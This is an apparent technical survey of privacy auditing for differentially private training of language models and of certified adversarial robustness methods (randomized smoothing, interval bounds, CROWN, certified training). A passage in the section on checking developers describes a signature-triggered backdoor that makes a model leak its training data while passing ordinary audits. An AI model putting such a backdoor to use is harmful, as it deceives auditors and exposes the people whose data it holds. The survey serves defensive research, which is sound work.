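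Loose accounting seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the proven and audited ε of DP-SGD. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier audits came within about 30% of the proven ε under several threat models, including some where the auditor saw only the final model. So developers cannot assume that a model with a proven ε of 8 is much more private than the proof guarantees.

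Modi and colleagues then added a filter to DP-SGD that scores each example with the model trained so far and drops the outliers. The proven ε stayed the same and accuracy barely fell, but a wide range of standard audits now measured an ε near zero. Either the filtered training is far more private than anyone has proved, or the audits rely on canaries that are easy to filter out. Modi and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and until someone determines which is true, a low audited ε is weak evidence of privacy.

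Training a large language model a thousand times is impractical, so researchers have developed audits that need only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and counts how many of these decisions an attack guesses correctly. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes a version for auditors who can see the gradients during training. Its estimated ε was 63% to 84% of the theoretical value, and it did better with 100 canaries than competing methods did with nearly 2,500.

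*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that works without planting anything in the training data. Web text and code already contain random strings such as hashes, and an auditor can generate as many new ones of the same kind as they like. The auditor mixes each string from the training data with, say, 31 new ones and checks whether the model assigns the original the highest probability. Blind guessing succeeds 3% of the time, and an ε of 2 limits the success rate to about 19%. Rossi and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models, after private fine-tuning on 197 such strings. To audit VaultGemma this way, an outsider would need to know which strings were in its training data.

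### Leakage after private fine-tuning

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test of repetition than web data does, because researchers can control how often a secret appears. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put 800 email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning dataset, each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models in the ordinary way, with clipping but no noise, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether it output the secret:

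| Model | Ordinary, 10 copies | Ordinary, 50 copies | Clipping only, 50 copies | ε = 5, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 62% | 83% | 0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 46% | 45% | 0% |

At ε = 5, none of 9,600 attempts succeeded, including 960 on secrets with 50 copies. Sampling ten answers per secret did not help the attacker. The proven guarantee is far weaker than this result, because 50 copies at ε = 5 have a combined ε of 250. The fine-tuned models assigned almost the same loss to the planted secrets as to similar ones that were not in their training data, so they had apparently learned very little about individual records.

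They had also learned less about their tasks. Each cell gives the score after ordinary fine-tuning and then at ε = 5:

| Model | Sorting news by topic (accuracy, %) | Judging whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy, %) | Finding personal details in text (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9 → 77.8 | 78.8 → 47.4 | 98.9 → 78.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 73.8 | 99.3 → 82.8 |
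| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6 → 74.7 | 74.6 → 58.0 | 96.7 → 74.5 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7 → 47.8 | 54.1 → 32.4 | 96.5 → 63.4 |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma's 32.4% is no better than guessing. These figures overstate the accuracy lost to private training, because Noor and colleagues used the same step size for private and ordinary training. When they chose settings for each model separately, Gemma 3 reached 72.4% on the sentence task at ε = 5 and VaultGemma reached 83.3% on news topics. The attack still recovered nothing with these settings.

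VaultGemma's private pre-training did not protect the data that Noor and colleagues added in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the model without differential privacy, using the separately chosen settings, it output 96% of the secrets that appeared ten times in that data.

Membership inference can succeed where extraction fails. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, measured it mainly on Pythia 1B, whose pre-training data was the Pile. They report the AUC, which is the chance that an attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5. The stronger attack compares the target with a model that the attacker has fine-tuned from the same starting point on similar data:

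| Fine-tuning data | Stronger attack, ε = 8 | Stronger attack, ε = 0.1 | Weaker attack, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the pre-training data | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Different from the pre-training data | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The weaker attack uses only the original pre-trained model for comparison, and at ε = 8 it does barely better than guessing. Marek and colleagues conclude that privacy risk rises when the fine-tuning data resembles the pre-training data, even if the two don't overlap. They recommend an ε below 0.1 for practical protection.

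However, the average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 at ε = 0.1 are too high to come only from the leakage that ε measures. If the training records are chosen at random, an ε of 0.1 limits the AUC to about 0.525. The training and outside records may have differed in some other way, the attacker's comparison model may have contained information about which records were in which group, or the training code may have had an error. Any of these could also have affected the results at ε = 8, where the difference between the two kinds of data is only 0.05.

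### Private fine-tuning on a public base

In 2024, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini criticized the common practice of pre-training on web data and then applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. Web text is publicly available, but it can contain sensitive details, such as the contact information that GPT-2 repeated. *VaultGemma* cites their criticism and warns that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security, because the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

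Private fine-tuning does little to remove what a model has already memorized. In tests by Marek and colleagues, Pythia 1B often still reproduced more than 460 passages from its pre-training data after private fine-tuning. Prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial input and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, reduced the number to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

The reply is that public pre-training makes private fine-tuning useful. A model that already handles language well needs only a small adjustment for a new task, which is easier to learn despite the noise. Noor and colleagues' results fit this. With separately chosen settings, private fine-tuning at ε = 5 lowered Gemma 3's score on the sentence task by about 8 points and VaultGemma's by about 23. The comparison is rough because VaultGemma also uses an older architecture and training recipe than Gemma 3.

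This is a good reason to keep using public pre-training, but it doesn't resolve the criticism of the label. If a hospital privately fine-tunes a public model on patient notes, the guarantee covers those notes, but not the people whose details were in the web data or a patient whose note had leaked onto the web before pre-training. Developers could avoid the confusion by stating which dataset their ε covers.

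### Checking that the developer followed the procedure

A differential privacy guarantee does not hold if the developer leaves out the noise. Noise lowers accuracy, so a company has a motive to reduce it quietly. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one component of Apple's system ran with differential privacy switched off and uploaded unprotected data.

An audit may catch such a failure but cannot prove that none exists. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a backdoor that a dishonest developer could use to make the model reveal its training data whenever a query contains a valid digital signature. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so an auditor's ordinary queries will practically never trigger the backdoor. Che and colleagues built a similar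 backdoor into models with over a billion parameters. One prompt recovered the hidden text word for word, but the usual audits, which check the model's loss on that text, did not detect it.

An outsider therefore needs evidence about the training itself. One source is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove they ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. An earlier system, Confidential-DPproof, took about 100 hours for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. Bell and colleagues reduced this to 3 hours on a laptop with a training method that lets the verifier confirm that the gradient is close to zero at each solution, instead of repeating all the steps that led there. This works only for convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, and the losses of neural networks are not convex. For a neural network with 10 million parameters,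 Ge and colleagues put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at more than a thousandfold in some cases.

Secure hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can issue a signed statement of which program it is running. Training a language model entirely inside one took 8 to 9.2 times as long as training it on ordinary graphics chips. Ge and colleagues instead had the graphics chips compute and clip the gradients, while the secure processor added the noise, updated the model and recomputed randomly chosen parts of the work. This added only 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time.

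Random checks can miss a developer who cheats rarely. In Ge and colleagues' tests, forging fewer than 50 steps, at most about 1% of the run, improved accuracy little or not at all and caused no measurable extra leakage. They tested only a few kinds of forgery and don't claim that all rare forgery is harmless.

Google already uses secure hardware to train models for its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. The phone uploads the data only if that list is in a public log, where anyone can read the programs. A key server gives the decryption key only to programs on the list. The accounting limits how often each device takes part, so a phrase typed a hundred times on one phone does not count as a hundred separate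 units.

In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model from the new system performed about as well as the existing model. Its ρ, the measure used in zero-concentrated differential privacy, was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. These values correspond to an ε of about 3.4 and 6.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses.

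Even a perfect proof that DP-SGD ran correctly doesn't show what data went into it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that with Confidential-DPproof, the developer, not the auditor, chooses the training data. A hospital could enter each patient under five different file numbers, and the proof would still be valid, but every patient would have much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. One possible remedy is to have people sign their own records, so the developer can prove that each record belongs to a single person.

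## How does adding noise to an input certify a prediction?

Private training adds noise to gradients while a model learns. Randomized smoothing adds noise to the inputs of a finished model instead. It turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest Pr[f(x + noise) = c]

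The noise is an independent Gaussian random number added to each pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. (This σ is not the noise multiplier of DP-SGD.) If f labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", then g labels the photograph "cat", even if f labels the clean photograph "dog".

### Why a small shift cannot overturn a large majority

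In a simple case, every input is a point on a line, and the base classifier labels each point "cat" or "dog". The noisy copies of an input x follow a bell curve centred on x. The area under the curve above the "cat" points is the share of noisy copies that the classifier labels "cat".

An adversarial example might lie in a thin sliver of "dog" points right next to x. If σ is 0.5 and the sliver is 0.01 wide, it can hold at most 0.8% of the area under the curve. The sliver can fool the base classifier, but it changes less than 1% of the votes.

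If the input moves a little to the right, the curve moves with it, but most of its area stays above the same points. If "cat" has 99% of the votes at x, it loses them fastest when all the "dog" points lie to the right of a single boundary. The last 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations from its centre, so with σ = 0.5 that boundary is 1.16 away from x. After a shift of 0.5, "cat" still has about 91% of the votes. Its share falls to 50% only when the shift reaches 1.16 and the centre of the curve is on the boundary.

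### The certificate

The same reasoning works for images with any number of pixels and classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- R is the certified radius.
- p_A is the probability that the base classifier returns the top class, A, on a noisy copy of x.
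- p_B is the same probability for the runner-up, B.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99, and it is negative when p is below a half.

The theorem still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. The simplest upper bound is p_B = 1 − p_A, which treats all the other votes as votes for one rival class. The formula then simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on p_A, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. For comparison, a change of 8/255 in each of 1,000 pixel values has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.

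This shortcut can give a much smaller radius than the full formula when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. If A has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, while the shortcut gives 0.13.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including neural networks of any size and design. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence known to work on full-size images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

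### The proof

The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points. For a particular change δ, the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud whose centre is a distance ‖δ‖ away. We know only how often the base classifier returns each class on the cloud around x, so the proof uses the worst classifier that matches those frequencies, which is the one that returns A least often on the cloud around x + δ.

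The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst base classifier. The lemma concerns tests of which of two distributions a point came from. It shows that, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a cutoff. This ratio is how many times more likely the point is under one distribution than under the other. The worst base classifier uses the same rule. It can return a class other than A on only a share 1 − p_A of the cloud around x, so it does this at the points that are most common around x + δ relative to how common they are around x.

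For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, the likelihood ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and a problem with 150,528 dimensions reduces to the bell curve on a line. The boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. Around x + δ, the share of votes for A is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

By the same argument, B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead as long as its lowest possible share is above B's highest, which is true exactly when ‖δ‖ is below R.

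Earlier certificates for smoothing, including one based on differential privacy, gave smaller radii for the same votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius R cannot be made larger without knowing more about the base classifier than p_A and p_B. For any change to the input longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction would be different.

A real network is rarely the worst case, so its predictions often hold beyond the certified radius R. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and changed its prediction within 1.5R for 17% of the images they tried, and within 2R for 53%. A stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

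*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) derives the same radius differently. It gives each class the score σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the class's share of the votes. Moving the input by a distance d changes any class's score by at most d. This limit on the rate of change makes the score a Lipschitz function of the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that smoothing guarantees this limit for any base classifier. The score of A therefore falls by at most d and the score of B rises by at most d, so A keeps its lead until d reaches half the gap between the two scores. In the example, the scores are 1.16 and −1.16, so half the gap is again 1.16.

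### Estimating the votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as A.
2. Classify a much larger number of new noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for A.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count. The bound is chosen so that it exceeds the true p_A with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
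4. If the bound is above 1/2, return A with the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

The second step needs new copies because A may have won the first round partly by luck. Counting the same votes again would then overstate p_A.

If the model classifies 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies as A, the lower bound on A's probability is about 0.990, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.16. If it classifies 991 of 1,000 copies as A, the share is the same, but the bound drops to about 0.978 and the radius to 1.00.

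Sampling also sets a ceiling on the radius. Even if all n copies vote for A, the true p_A could be slightly below 1. The lower bound in this case is α^(1/n), because n unanimous votes would have a probability below α if p_A were any smaller. The table gives the ceiling for α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies, all voting for A | Lower bound on p_A | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
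| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, no image can get a certified radius above 0.95, however stable its prediction is. Using a million copies takes ten times as much computation and raises this maximum by only about half a σ, so a developer who needs larger radii has to use more noise.

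Running the base classifier this often makes certification slow. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each small CIFAR-10 photograph and 110 seconds for each one from ImageNet. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, note that a certificate still typically takes tens of thousands of runs. They replace sampling noisy images with a calculation on the classifier's output probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions than the images, and report that this cuts the computation by nearly a factor of ten.

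### Abstentions and wrong certificates

Predicting a class without certifying a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Their program returns the most common class only if its lead over the runner-up is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and otherwise abstains. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

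The certification procedure can abstain even when the winner is clear, because it requires A to have more than half of all votes. If A has 45% and no other class has more than 30%, the smoothed classifier predicts A, but the procedure gives no certificate. This happens more often as σ grows and the votes spread over more classes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) reports an abstention rate of 3.8% at σ = 0.12 and 29% at σ = 1, and suggests estimating p_B separately, which would avoid many of these abstentions.

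An attacker can also cause abstentions within the certified radius. The certificate covers an ideal smoothed classifier with exact vote shares, but a deployed system has only a sample of the votes. Near the edge of the radius, an altered image may leave A with barely more than half of the votes. The ideal prediction is still A, but the system will often abstain. The attacker still can't make it return another class, except with the small probability α. A developer can guard against these abstentions by certifying a smaller radius in which A keeps a clear lead. In the example with a radius of 1.16, A is certain to keep at least 60% of the votes for any change shorter than about 1.04.

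The certificate can also be wrong. If the sampled noise happens to favour A, the lower bound may exceed the true p_A, and the stated radius may then be too large. With α = 0.001, the chance of this is at most one in a thousand for each image, or at most ten wrong certificates on average among 10,000 images. Lowering α to one in a million reduces this risk and, with 100,000 noisy copies, lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

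### Making the base model tolerate noise

The theorem holds for every base classifier, but it gives a useful radius only if the classifier classifies noisy images correctly. The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the certified radius in the example is 1.16. An ordinary network is not trained on such noisy images and tends to misclassify them.

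The standard remedy is to add Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images and keep their correct labels. Lin and colleagues point out that this requires more computation during training and can lower accuracy on clean images. Because the model has to be trained on noisy images, a developer can't simply add a certificate to an existing model.

Another option is to remove the noise before classifying the image, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020 as denoised smoothing. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser and combined it with an ordinary image classifier, without retraining either. Diffusion models generate pictures by gradually removing noise, so they are already trained for the task.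 The proof doesn't depend on the denoiser working well. If it turns a noisy cat into a dog, A loses a vote and the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid.

The certified radius doesn't depend directly on the number of pixels, but larger images can tolerate more noise. Shrinking an image from 224 to 56 pixels per side averages blocks of 16 pixels, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of four. A large image with σ = 0.5 is therefore about as recognizable as a small one with σ = 0.125. The same visible change also has a larger ℓ2 norm in a larger image, which partly offsets this advantage.

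### Why the noise level cannot simply vary

A small σ preserves detail but limits the radius, while a large σ allows larger radii but makes many images unrecognizable. The best σ differs from one image to another, so it is tempting to try several values on each image and report the largest radius.

This breaks the proof, because the certificate for x applies to a smoothed classifier that uses the same σ at x and at every altered version of x. Suppose the program chooses σ = 1 for a photograph of a cat and certifies "cat" within a radius of 1.5. For a copy altered by only 0.3, it might choose σ = 0.25, and most votes with that noise might be for "dog", so the prediction would change well inside the certified radius. Súkeník and colleagues identified three papers from 2020 and 2021 with invalid certificates of this kind.

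They then found that σ could vary very little even if the proof allowed for it, because in high dimensions even slightly different noise levels are easy to tell apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. With σ = 0.5 the noise almost always has a length between 26.6 and 28.8, and with σ = 0.45 it is usually close to 24.9. A base classifier could return "cat" for every point more than 26.3 away from x and "dog" for every closer point. If σ is 0.5 at x and 0.45 at a neighbouring point, nearly all the votes are for "cat" at x and for "dog" at the neighbour, even if the two points are almost identical.

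Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but a certificate that assumes nothing about the network must hold even for one that does. For a CIFAR-10 image x with p_A = 0.999, Súkeník and colleagues show that no certificate is possible for a neighbouring point whose σ is less than 95.3% of the σ at x. For ImageNet images the limit is 99.4%. Their own method, which changes σ very slowly across the space of images, raised the maximum certified radius at low noise levels but did not significantly change accuracy on clean images.

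### Dual randomized smoothing

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2026) avoids this limit by proving that σ does not change near the input. Suppose the program chooses the same σ everywhere within a distance R_σ of x, and ordinary smoothing with that σ certifies the predicted class within a distance R_c. Within R_σ, the program is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ, so the original theorem applies and the prediction can't change within the smaller of the two distances. Beyond R_σ, σ can vary freely.

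The difficulty is to prove that σ stays constant. Some earlier researchers divided the space of images into regions as test images arrived, and stored the σ for each region. But the predictions then depended on the order of the images, which an attacker might be able to manipulate. Sun and colleagues instead treat the choice of σ as another classification problem and smooth it too:

1. Add noise with a fixed standard deviation, such as 1, to many copies of the image. A separate network, the variance estimator, votes on each copy for one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.
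2. Use the winning level as σ, and calculate R_σ from the votes with the usual formula.
3. Add noise with this σ to new copies of the original image, classify them, and calculate R_c.
4. Return the predicted class with the smaller of the two radii.

If the estimator's output of σ = 0.5 is certified within a radius of 0.8 and the label "cat" within 1.16, the final radius is 0.8, the smaller of the two. The fixed noise level for the estimator should be at least as large as the largest level it can output. Otherwise, the estimator's sampling ceiling could limit the final radius.

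Both certificates can fail, so Sun and colleagues allow each a failure probability of α/2. The chance that at least one fails is then at most α, even if the failures are related. The stricter bounds reduce the radius only slightly. With σ = 1, 100,000 copies and 99% of the votes for A, the radius from the classification step falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues calculate a rough radius for each training image at every candidate σ, using only 100 noisy copies. They give each candidate a target probability proportional to e^radius instead of treating the best σ as the only right answer, because a poor choice is much more harmful for some images than for others. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, the middle level gets a target of 71%. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it gets only 36%, since any of the three would do nearly as well.

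The dual system took 22.6 seconds on average to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. The extra time lets one system certify both small and large radii. However, with the same off-the-shelf denoiser and classifier, the best fixed σ for each radius certified more images correctly than the dual system did. A developer who cares about only one radius may therefore be better off with a fixed σ.

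*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues) adapts to each input while keeping the total noise budget fixed. It first uses a noisy copy of the image to create a mask that hides the parts irrelevant to the task. It then applies the mask to the original image, adds new noise and classifies the image using both noisy versions. Masking reduces the total change an attacker can make by altering every pixel slightly, so the second version needs less noise for the same certificate. This helps against attacks limited in the ℓ∞ norm but not those limited in ℓ2, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into the unmasked parts.

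## How can robustness be proved without random sampling?

Deterministic methods don't need the noisy copies that randomized smoothing uses, and they avoid its small chance of a wrong certificate. Some calculate how far the network's output can move over all the allowed inputs at once. Others limit in advance how much the network can stretch the distance between any two inputs.

### Pushing a range through the network

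A typical neural network layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a range for every input, such as each pixel value plus or minus 0.01, and calculates a range for every number in each layer in turn, ending with the class scores. If the lowest score in the predicted class's range is above the highest score in every other class's range, no allowed change to the input can alter the prediction.

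Take a tiny network with inputs x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and two scores:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which is the score for "cat"
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is the score for "dog"

At the input (1, 0.5), "cat" scores 1.5 and "dog" scores 0.5, a margin of 1. Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. Then x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.7. The "cat" score, x₁ + x₂, is at least 1.1, and the "dog" score, x₁ − x₂, is at most 0.9, so "cat" scores higher for every change the attacker can make.

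If the attacker can change each input by 0.4, x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. The sum ranges from 0.7 to 2.3. The difference ranges from −0.3 to 1.3, and ReLU raises the lower bound to 0. IBP therefore allows for a "cat" score of 0.7 and a "dog" score of 1.3, which gives a margin of −0.6, so the proof fails.

No input produces those two scores together. "Cat" scores 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.6, and "dog" scores 1.3 only if x₁ is 1.4. The bound is loose because IBP treats the two hidden units as independent, although both depend on the same x₁. The true lowest margin is 0.2.

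For a full layer with weights W and constants b, IBP tracks the centre and half-width of each range:

new centre = W × old centre + b

new half-width = |W| × old half-width

Here |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The method then applies ReLU to both ends of each range. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, but the ranges can widen quickly with every layer.

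### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a family of methods based on linear relaxation, keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs instead of a single number. Weighted sums are already linear, so only ReLU causes difficulty. If a unit's sum z is always positive, ReLU leaves it alone, and if z is always negative, ReLU outputs zero. A unit is unstable if z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u. CROWN then encloses ReLU between two straight lines:

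α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ (u/(u − l)) × (z − l), for any α from 0 to 1

In the example with changes of up to 0.4, only h₂ is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 1.3. It is therefore at most 0.8125 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.3). Subtracting this from h₁ = x₁ + x₂ gives

margin ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.1, where it is 0.05. Since this minimum is positive, CROWN proves robustness. IBP could not, because it allowed x₁ to take different values in the two scores.

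Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. A version called α-CROWN searches for good values. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this as optimizing over a family of lower bounds. Stopping the search early can weaken the bound but never makes it false. In the example, α makes no difference because h₂ counts against "cat", so only its upper line matters.

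CROWN works backwards from the scores to the inputs, one layer at a time, and needs a range for every hidden unit to draw the lines. This takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, tried to save memory by computing some of these ranges with IBP, but this changed the final bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and almost 800 in a six-layer one. Splitting the weights across two graphics chips and assembling each layer only when needed cut peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds.

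### Branch and bound

If the attacker can change each input by 0.45, CROWN fails too, with a lowest margin of −0.1. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases, here according to the sign of the unstable unit's sum:

- If x₁ − x₂ is positive, h₂ equals x₁ − x₂. The margin is then 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ − x₂ is negative or zero, h₂ is 0. The margin is then x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

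"Cat" wins in both cases, so the proof is complete. The table gives the lowest margin that each method can establish:

| Allowed change to each input | IBP | CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A network with k unstable units can require up to 2^k cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice, a good bound often settles a case before the program splits every unit. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adds the conditions that define each case to the CROWN calculation, with adjustable weights β, so it doesn't have to solve a separate optimization problem for each case. It can also split the ranges of the inputs instead of the hidden units. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a graphics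 chip can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once. The program stops when it has a proof, finds an input that changes the prediction, or runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the contest, narrowly ahead of a new tool called Vibecheck. Three tools solved all 186 tasks on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each, within about two minutes per task. When researchers first posed these tasks, some took days and others never finished. Larger networks are still difficult to verify. For example, the contest's image transformers have only two or three layers because the benchmark's organizers shrank them to make verification feasible.

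### Training networks for verification

Ordinary networks tend to have many unstable units, which produce too many cases to check. Adversarial training doesn't fix this. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network this way on handwritten digits, and strong attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.1 failed on 99% of the test digits. Yet a verifier with 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten.

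Certified training computes the loss for each example from the lowest margins that IBP allows instead of from the actual scores. In the tiny network with changes of up to 0.4, the ordinary loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31, and the IBP loss is ln(1 + e^0.6), or 1.04. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to narrow the ranges. In one comparison by Mao and colleagues, IBP training left about a third as many unstable units as an advanced form of adversarial training.

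Training with CROWN's bounds usually produces worse networks than training with IBP's, even though CROWN's are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites two findings that help to explain this. The first is that tighter bounds can make the loss jump when the parameters change slightly, which makes it harder to minimize. The second is that training with IBP leads to parameters for which the IBP ranges are fairly accurate, and training with other bounds doesn't have the same effect.

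To make IBP accurate, however, training has to restrict the parameters so much that the network loses accuracy. Recent methods therefore use IBP only in part. The true worst-case loss lies between the loss on an adversarial example that an attack has found and the IBP loss. In the tiny network, the worst allowed input has a loss of 0.60, so an attack can reach at most 0.60, compared with 1.04 for IBP. A method called MTL-IBP mixes the two:

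loss = (1 − w) × attack loss + w × IBP loss

Other methods combine IBP and attacks differently. SABR applies IBP to a small box around an adversarial example instead of to the full range of inputs. TAPS uses IBP for the first layers and an attack for the rest. None of these losses is a guaranteed upper limit on the worst case, but this doesn't weaken the certificate, because the proof comes from a verifier that checks the trained network with tight bounds.

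Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, published in June 2026, replaces the attack loss and leaves the IBP part unchanged. It first trains a teacher network on adversarial examples. It then gives a student network of the same design an altered image and trains it to match the teacher's probabilities for the original. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes for a larger one. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the student instead aims for a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gentler target makes the loss smoother. The verifier again certified none of the first ten images for any teacher, but it certified 28% to 99% of test images for the students, depending on the task.

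The weight w has to be chosen carefully. Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on a set of small photographs. Lowering w raised accuracy on unaltered images. At first it also raised the share of images that the verifier could certify, but lowering w further made that share fall sharply.

AD-CERT did slightly better than most earlier methods, but small differences in this field can come from unequal tuning. Mao and colleagues' CTBench library runs the main methods with the same network, training schedule and verifier. In published results for one digit-recognition task, plain IBP left about 8% more images uncertified than the best newer method, but the difference was only about 2.5% after equal tuning. Unequal tuning is less of a concern for AD-CERT's results because Melis and colleagues built it on CTBench and mostly compared it with the library's figures.

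Even networks trained for verification can be slow to check. On six of them, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within the limit of 1,000 seconds per task. For one network, it ran out of time on 14% of the images.

### Networks with limited stretching

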